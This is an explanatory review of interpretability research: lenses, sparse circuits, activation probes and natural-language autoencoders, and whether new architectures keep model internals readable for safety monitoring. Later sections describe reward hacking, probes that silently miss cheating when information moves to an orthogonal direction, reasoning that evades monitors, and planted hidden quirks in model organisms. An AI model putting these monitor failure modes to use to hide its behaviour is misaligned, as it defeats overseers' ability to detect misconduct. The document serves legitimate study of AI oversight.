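The table counts an operand as "readable" if more than half of its values lie within 0.1 of 0 or 1 and its variance is at least 0.003. The variance floor enforces the same 0.003 threshold, and many operands settle just above it. Oskin warns that the count can therefore swing by tens of percentage points between checkpoints. The threshold also excludes rare features, including detectors for most individual words, because an on–off detector that is active on fewer than about 3 tokens in 1,000 has a variance below 0.003. Conversely, an operand can meet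 both conditions even if the inputs that activate it have nothing in common.

These readable units didn't make the middle layers directly readable. The logit lens decoded those layers with 5 to 8% accuracy, compared with 30 to 36% for a fitted map. It decoded the output of 39% of the feed-forward units to a nameable category of words. That figure rose to 65% when a unit could pass with either the logit lens or a fitted one, but this gave each unit two chances. Also constraining what the units write may not help. In Oskin's earlier work, tying the output of attention heads to the vocabulary made them favour common tokens regardless of context.

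For the prompt "It was the best of times, it was the", the plain lens showed words related to the answer, "worst", only in the last three layers. A tuned lens showed "worst" at layer 3 and "opposite" at layer 5. The two readings aren't strictly comparable, because Oskin applied the plain lens at the final position and the tuned lens at whichever position gave the most relevant output.

Oskin then added a penalty on operands that are active together. Changing a concept now typically required editing one unit instead of 562. The prediction of "than" after "The cat is much bigger" depended on about 15 main contributors, compared with 31 before the penalty and about 1,200 in a conventional model. But the share of readable operands fell from 78% to 62%, so the penalty did not make the model easier to understand by every measure. Prediction quality was unchanged, although he suspects that a model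 with fewer shared parts may handle new combinations of ideas less well.

### Fewer connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) limit the number of nonzero weights by setting all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero after each training step. This favours one large weight over many small ones, the opposite of weight decay. Their sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000.

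Unlike weight decay, this rule favours particular axes. The two-dimensional identity matrix has two nonzero entries, but after a 45-degree rotation it has four. The rule also limits each neuron to reading from and writing to a few coordinates of the stream, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many of them.

The researchers trained their models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, a pruning algorithm searched for the smallest set of units that could perform it while all other units were fixed at their average values. These units and the connections between them form a *circuit*. The sparse model's circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model with the same training loss.

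The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. The first MLP produces one signal that identifies the opening quotation mark and another that records whether it is single or double. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find that quotation mark and copies the second to the end of the string.

Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging an open-bracket signal over all the preceding text. Brackets make up a smaller share of the text in a long list, so the model should lose track of the depth there. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. This successful prediction is stronger evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small size.

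At a fixed model size, reducing the number of nonzero weights makes predictions worse. Enlarging the model while keeping that number the same improves predictions and makes circuits smaller, and OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* takes this as a sign that larger models could be both capable and interpretable. Gao and colleagues are less hopeful in their paper, where they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and the team had difficulty keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a member of the team describes the need for special pretraining as a downside they accept because the circuits are so clean.

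They also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the two to correspond layer by layer, with learned maps between their states. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and mapped that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. A similar test on the colon after "while True" had a weaker effect.

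### When the measure becomes the target

All these methods improve a measurable proxy for readability, such as early accuracy, crisp values or small circuits. In an ordinary network, the proxy may be a good guide to whether a person would understand the computation. Training or searching for a high score can make it a worse guide, because anything that raises the score counts, including dead operands. Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability".

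*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* repeats their experiment on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with a weaker result on the third. But the pruning algorithm also found a circuit for the nonsense task of following a male name with "is" and a female name with "when". This circuit needed about 30 units, compared with about 10 for choosing "he" or "she". A small circuit that performs a task is therefore weak evidence that the full model performs it the same way.

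The clearest failure involved prompts like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". If the two people always have different genders, a network can either match the pronoun to the first name or choose the gender opposite to the second name's. Only the first rule works when both names have the same gender. On same-gender prompts, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many pruned circuits got almost none right. They had apparently kept the second rule and lost the one the full model relied on.

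Normalization was part of the problem, as it was with SoLU. Removing most units shrinks the final state, and the last normalization then scales up what remains, so a few units that contribute little in the full model can look sufficient on their own. When the researcher held the normalization at its original scale, the circuits became much larger. They also handled same-gender prompts better in a large model but worse in a smaller one.

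The replication set unused units to zero instead of their averages because this produced smaller circuits, though its author later thought the averages might have been more faithful. The results therefore don't directly refute the circuits that Gao and colleagues checked by hand, and the author blames the pruning method, not sparse training. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) looks at single weights and finds explanations for a substantial share of the nonzero ones, far more than in dense models. That supports sparse training without relying on the size of a task's circuit.

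A commenter on the replication points out another way to get a misleadingly small circuit. If one unit adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the score unchanged, although each unit affects it. A search that can choose which units to remove will find such pairs. The commenter recommends removing random or deliberately unfavourable subsets of the units outside the circuit, since a faithful circuit should keep working whichever of those units are removed.

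A loss at every layer has a similar loophole. A network could write a decodable guess into the stream at each layer but do its main computation in directions that barely affect the unembedding's output. The lens would give good answers at every layer, even if no later layer used them. A researcher could test for this by removing the guess from a middle layer, as was done with the triangle network's intermediate results. If the later layers still produced the right output, they were not relying on the guess.

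## What this means for relying on interpretability

Few developers train their models to be readable, but some already depend on being able to read them. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring. A *probe* is a small classifier that looks for one chosen property in a network's intermediate states, or activations. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports probes that detect *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score by cheating, fast enough for real-time use. (Goodfire sells interpretability tools.)

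Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a complete account of how networks work. It now favours work that could help safety within 18 months, partly because a model's written reasoning may become a poorer guide to what the model is doing (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, though Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar turn towards practical problems a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

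An architecture with less readable middle layers would make interpretability less useful, both as a safeguard and as a research method. Two widely used open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3, already have altered skip paths.

### What each tool assumes

The newest tools describe activations in sentences. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, using examples where researchers know the answer. A *natural language autoencoder* is trained without known answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the model they want to read. One copy receives an activation in place of a word's embedding and writes a description of the activation. The other receives only the description and tries to reproduce the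 activation. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reproductions.

The table compares these explainers with the older tools. For the fitted tools, the third column gives changes that refitting alone probably wouldn't repair.

| Tool | What it assumes | Design change that would break it | Cost of refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | The layer uses the output's coordinates | Layers with coordinates of their own | Nothing to refit |
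| Tuned lens | One affine map per layer links the state to the output | Coordinates that vary with the input | About 250 training steps |
| Jacobian lens | A direction affects the output similarly in most contexts | Long loops, or later layers whose effects cancel on average | 10 to 1,000 prompts |
| Probe | A known concept has a consistent direction | Storing a concept in different streams for different inputs | New labelled examples for each concept |
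| Sparse autoencoder | A state is the sum of a few directions from a fixed dictionary | States in which very many features are active at once | Training a second network and labelling its features again |
| Activation-to-text explainer | A language model can learn to describe one state vector | Content spread over several vectors, or a model that doesn't produce text | From 10 GPU hours to reinforcement learning on two copies of the model |

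Refitting most of these tools takes little compute compared with training a large model. The Jacobian lens needs one backward pass, a calculation of derivatives, for each dimension of the stream and each prompt. Ten prompts and a stream of 1,600 numbers therefore require 16,000 passes over short texts. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda considers this feasible even for the largest models. *Activation Oracles* (2025) gives a training time of 10 hours on an H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips, for a model with 8 billion weights, and 90 hours on the newer H200 for one with 70 billion.

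Natural language autoencoders take a lot of compute to use as well as to train, because they generate hundreds of tokens for every activation. Describing every position in a 100,000-token transcript at 300 tokens each would take 30 million tokens. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls them impractical for large-scale monitoring during training.

A harder problem is noticing that a tool needs refitting. The logit lens often returns obvious nonsense when it fails, but a probe can fail without any visible sign. Suppose a probe scores how far the state extends along one direction and raises an alarm when the score is above 0.5. Cheating normally gives a score of 1. If a new version of the model stores the same information at right angles to that direction, the score is 0 whether or not the model cheats, so the developer sees no alarms, just as if the model were well behaved.

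Explainers can fail in a more misleading way, since they write fluent text whatever input they receive. Anthropic's autoencoder described a prompt about a rabbit and a carrot as containing the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. A reader can check that claim against the prompt, but has no transcript of the model's reasoning to check claims about that reasoning. *how robust are natural language autoencoders* points out that the training objective does not require explanations to be legible or accurate, and says that Anthropic found most of the claims in them implausible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues answer that false details usually fit the theme of the text, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

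### Readability as an accident of design

On a pessimistic view, today's models are readable because of choices that engineers made for other reasons, and the next efficient design may not be readable. The training loss depends only on the output, so it doesn't directly favor readable middle layers. Skip connections, for example, became standard because they make deep networks trainable. GPT-2 and the similar GPT-Neo both have them, but the plain logit lens works on GPT-2 and mostly fails on GPT-Neo, and nobody has established which difference between the two models is responsible.

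Engineers select new designs by loss, speed and memory use, and no one designed xHC or Ouro to be hard to read. But the filters in xHC weaken the reasons for its streams to share a format, and that model scored higher than the mHC version it was compared with. Ouro's intermediate states depart from the output format during every pass through its loop.

Efficiency could also favour reasoning in vectors over reasoning in words. A token from a vocabulary of 262,144 carries at most 18 bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, can hold 65,536 bits. A network can use only a small part of that, but even one percent is about 36 times what a token holds. Developers who find a way to train long chains of vectors well would have a strong commercial reason to use it.

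On this view, fitted tools only postpone the problem, because researchers build and test them with concepts they already know. The Jacobian lens identifies concepts that correspond to single tokens. Nanda notes that many models split numbers into digits, so a model may well have a direction for twenty-two that no single token matches. A very capable model could have many useful concepts that people have no word for, and nobody could supply the labelled examples that probes for them would need.

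Models' written reasoning is a precedent. It is readable because models learned from human text, and developers came to rely on it for monitoring before anyone could guarantee that it would last, but models can now do more reasoning without writing it out.

### Readability as a result of reuse

On the optimistic view, more capable models should benefit more from a shared format, whatever their architecture. A capable model must combine facts in ways its training never specified, which is easier if all its parts share a format. In the earlier example, a shared direction gave a tenfold saving with 20 sources and 20 uses of a concept. With 200 of each, the saving is a hundredfold.

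*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives evidence that the shared format matters most for difficult thinking. When the researchers suppressed the part of the state that the Jacobian lens reads, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input but did worse at more complex internal reasoning. If that holds generally, a model can't move its most sophisticated planning out of the readable part without losing ability.

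The same researchers tested whether models reason with the concepts they are ready to talk about. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect, but did not train its behaviour in uninterrupted conversations. That behaviour still improved. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens readings, and removing the representations of those words largely reversed the improvement. Training on human language may tie a model's internal concepts to words more tightly than we would expect from the loss alone.

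Improvements in efficiency also don't always make networks less readable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata revisits InceptionV1, an image classifier whose last layer once seemed to have almost no interpretable neurons. He keeps the model size and training data the same but changes the architecture to help deep layers learn, and finds 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He blames the earlier confusion on faults in the architecture and on weak tools. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) likewise report that the MLP neurons of language models are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely. Both works come from Goodfire, and Cammarata calls his a working hypothesis. They count against the idea that better performance generally produces tangled networks, but they concern the readability of individual units,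 so they don't show that a lens will work.

Tools have also improved quickly. The R-lens reads the middle layers of DeepSeek-V4-Flash despite its four streams. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, a further version that sorts each layer's states into clusters, estimates derivatives for each cluster, and learns how much weight to give each one, which in practice mostly means discarding clusters that give poor readings. The result is still one matrix per layer, and it finds known intermediate concepts more reliably than either predecessor. Some of the noise in earlier readings therefore came from how researchers averaged the derivatives, not from the models.

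Natural language autoencoders may be the best support for this position. Activations reproduced from their descriptions account for 0.6 to 0.8 of the original activations' variance, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect. The part of the state that the Jacobian lens can express in single words accounts for at most 0.1.

That comparison makes the autoencoders look somewhat better than they are. Before the main training, the two copies learn from ordinary summaries of the text the model has just read, and this alone yields a score of 0.3 to 0.4. About half of the final score may therefore reflect the text itself rather than the model's interpretation of it. Even at a score of 0.7, a description could also omit something important, such as a plan that accounts for 1% of the variance. The descriptions remain readable partly because the researchers add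 a penalty that keeps the copy writing them close to its starting point.

### What the two views disagree about

Both views accept that the plain logit lens may stop working. They disagree about whether a fitted tool could still recover the important information once the architecture no longer keeps the layers aligned, and about whether researchers would find it without knowing what to look for.

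Existing models are a weak test of the first point. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3 have unusual skip paths, but each part still writes into a format that many later parts read. Ouro is a harder case, because the Jacobian lens failed to track "Italy" from one pass to the next, although the concept was present in both. That result supports the pessimistic view of that tool but doesn't test the others. The most informative models would be transformers without skip connections and models that learn to reason in vectors from the start of training. If lenses and explainers fitted to these models still found the intermediate steps of a problem, and editing those steps changed the answer, reuse would be enough to keep a model readable. If every tool failed on models that solved the problems well, that would be strong evidence against the optimistic view.

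The evidence on the second point is better. To test whether a tool can find hidden behaviour, researchers plant some in a model, which they call a *model organism*. They usually do this by training a finished model on a narrow set of examples. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Model Organism Lottery* whether this makes the behaviour unrealistically easy to find.

The researchers built 61 models from two small open models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B. Each had one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military contexts. The researchers used seven methods to instill the quirks. One placed the relevant examples inside OLMo's original preference training, where the model learns which of two answers is better, so it picked up the quirk along with everything else. They adjusted the training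 so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Most had rates within 6 percentage points of the model that acquired the quirk in the original preference training.

The tools nevertheless did much better on some of these models than on others. Models that acquired the quirk during the original preference training were usually among the hardest to interpret. The researchers also trained 96 models on text written by the first set. An investigator using activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the original models and 16.3% in the new ones. Changing the source of the training data also affected the tools' performance, even with the same quirk and training method, but changing the order of the data made little difference. No ranking of the training methods held across quirks, tools and base models.

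A tool can thus succeed on one model and fail on another that has the same architecture and behaves similarly. This weakens the inference from current tests that fitted tools will adapt. The harder models may still have readable states, because the oracles read activations from prompts that didn't trigger the quirk. Narrow training may leave traces of submarines even in a conversation about gardening, while more realistic training may leave them only where submarines are relevant. In that case, the gardening conversation contains no traces for the tool to find, and the tool might do well once the conversation turns to a navy. The experiment shows that planted quirks can make auditing look easier than it is, but it is weaker evidence about monitors that watch a model while it misbehaves.

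The quirks were also benign, and the models were small. In a test on a larger model, Claude Haiku 3.5, Anthropic gave the model a single hidden motive for dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An automated auditor using a natural language autoencoder identified the motive in 12 to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3% using other tools. This was a large improvement, but the auditor still failed most of the time.

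The evidence supports the pessimistic view about direct readability, which varies widely among existing models. For fitted readability, the evidence somewhat favors the optimistic view, as long as researchers know which concept they are looking for. There is little evidence for either view about unknown concepts in models that don't reason in anything like words.

### What developers can do

A developer who changes the architecture or optimizer could measure readability as routinely as loss. A reasonable test would use problems with known intermediate steps and record how often each lens ranks the right concept among its top ten tokens at each layer. If the plain lens gets worse and the fitted ones don't, the coordinates have probably changed and refitting should help. If they all get worse, the content may have moved somewhere the lenses don't cover, and existing monitors need rechecking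 before anyone relies on them. Erasing the concept and checking whether the answer changes would show whether the model uses it.

To attribute a change to one component, developers need runs that differ only in that component, and more than one run of each kind. In the informal comparison of multi-stream models, the mHC and mHC-lite models became readable 13 layers apart. Suppose the layer where a model becomes readable varies by chance with a standard deviation of 5. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of about 7 layers, so a gap of 13 would be suggestive at best. With four runs of each kind, the difference between the averages would have a standard deviation of about 3.5, and the same gap would be hard to attribute to chance. Repeating runs is practical with small models, although the result may not carry over to large ones.

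Much of the uncertainty about older models comes from missing records. The GPT-2 paper doesn't state its weight decay, and researchers have to infer whether several other models tie their embeddings or used dropout. Publishing these settings, along with the optimizer, the initial weights and some training checkpoints, would take little effort and would let outsiders test the 2020 explanation properly. Checkpoints would also help auditors. Szablewski and colleagues got their best results by comparing a model with its version from before the quirk, but they warn that many real models have no such natural reference. A developer usually has an earlier checkpoint and could share it with an auditor.

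They advise benchmark builders to plant each behaviour by several methods and in several base models, report how strongly each model shows it, and include the harder students. A tool that succeeds on one model organism has passed only one test, which may have been easy.

Developers already compare generations of models on how informative their written reasoning is, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra. They could publish the same comparison for readings of the models' internal computation. Both measures are more trustworthy if nobody trains on them. A model rewarded for acceptable-looking reasoning may learn to write it regardless of how it reaches its answers, and a network rewarded for good lens scores may produce them without using the information the lens shows.

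Finally, a monitoring system needs checks that won't all fail at once. In OpenAI's system, the probes are followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and then a human response. The company also tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current internal traffic. Recorded incidents can show that a probe is broken, because a working probe would flag the known cheating. After a change of architecture, the old recordings of activations can't be used for this test because they come from a different network. The developer has to run the new model on the same situations and, if it no longer cheats in them, find other examples to test the probe on.
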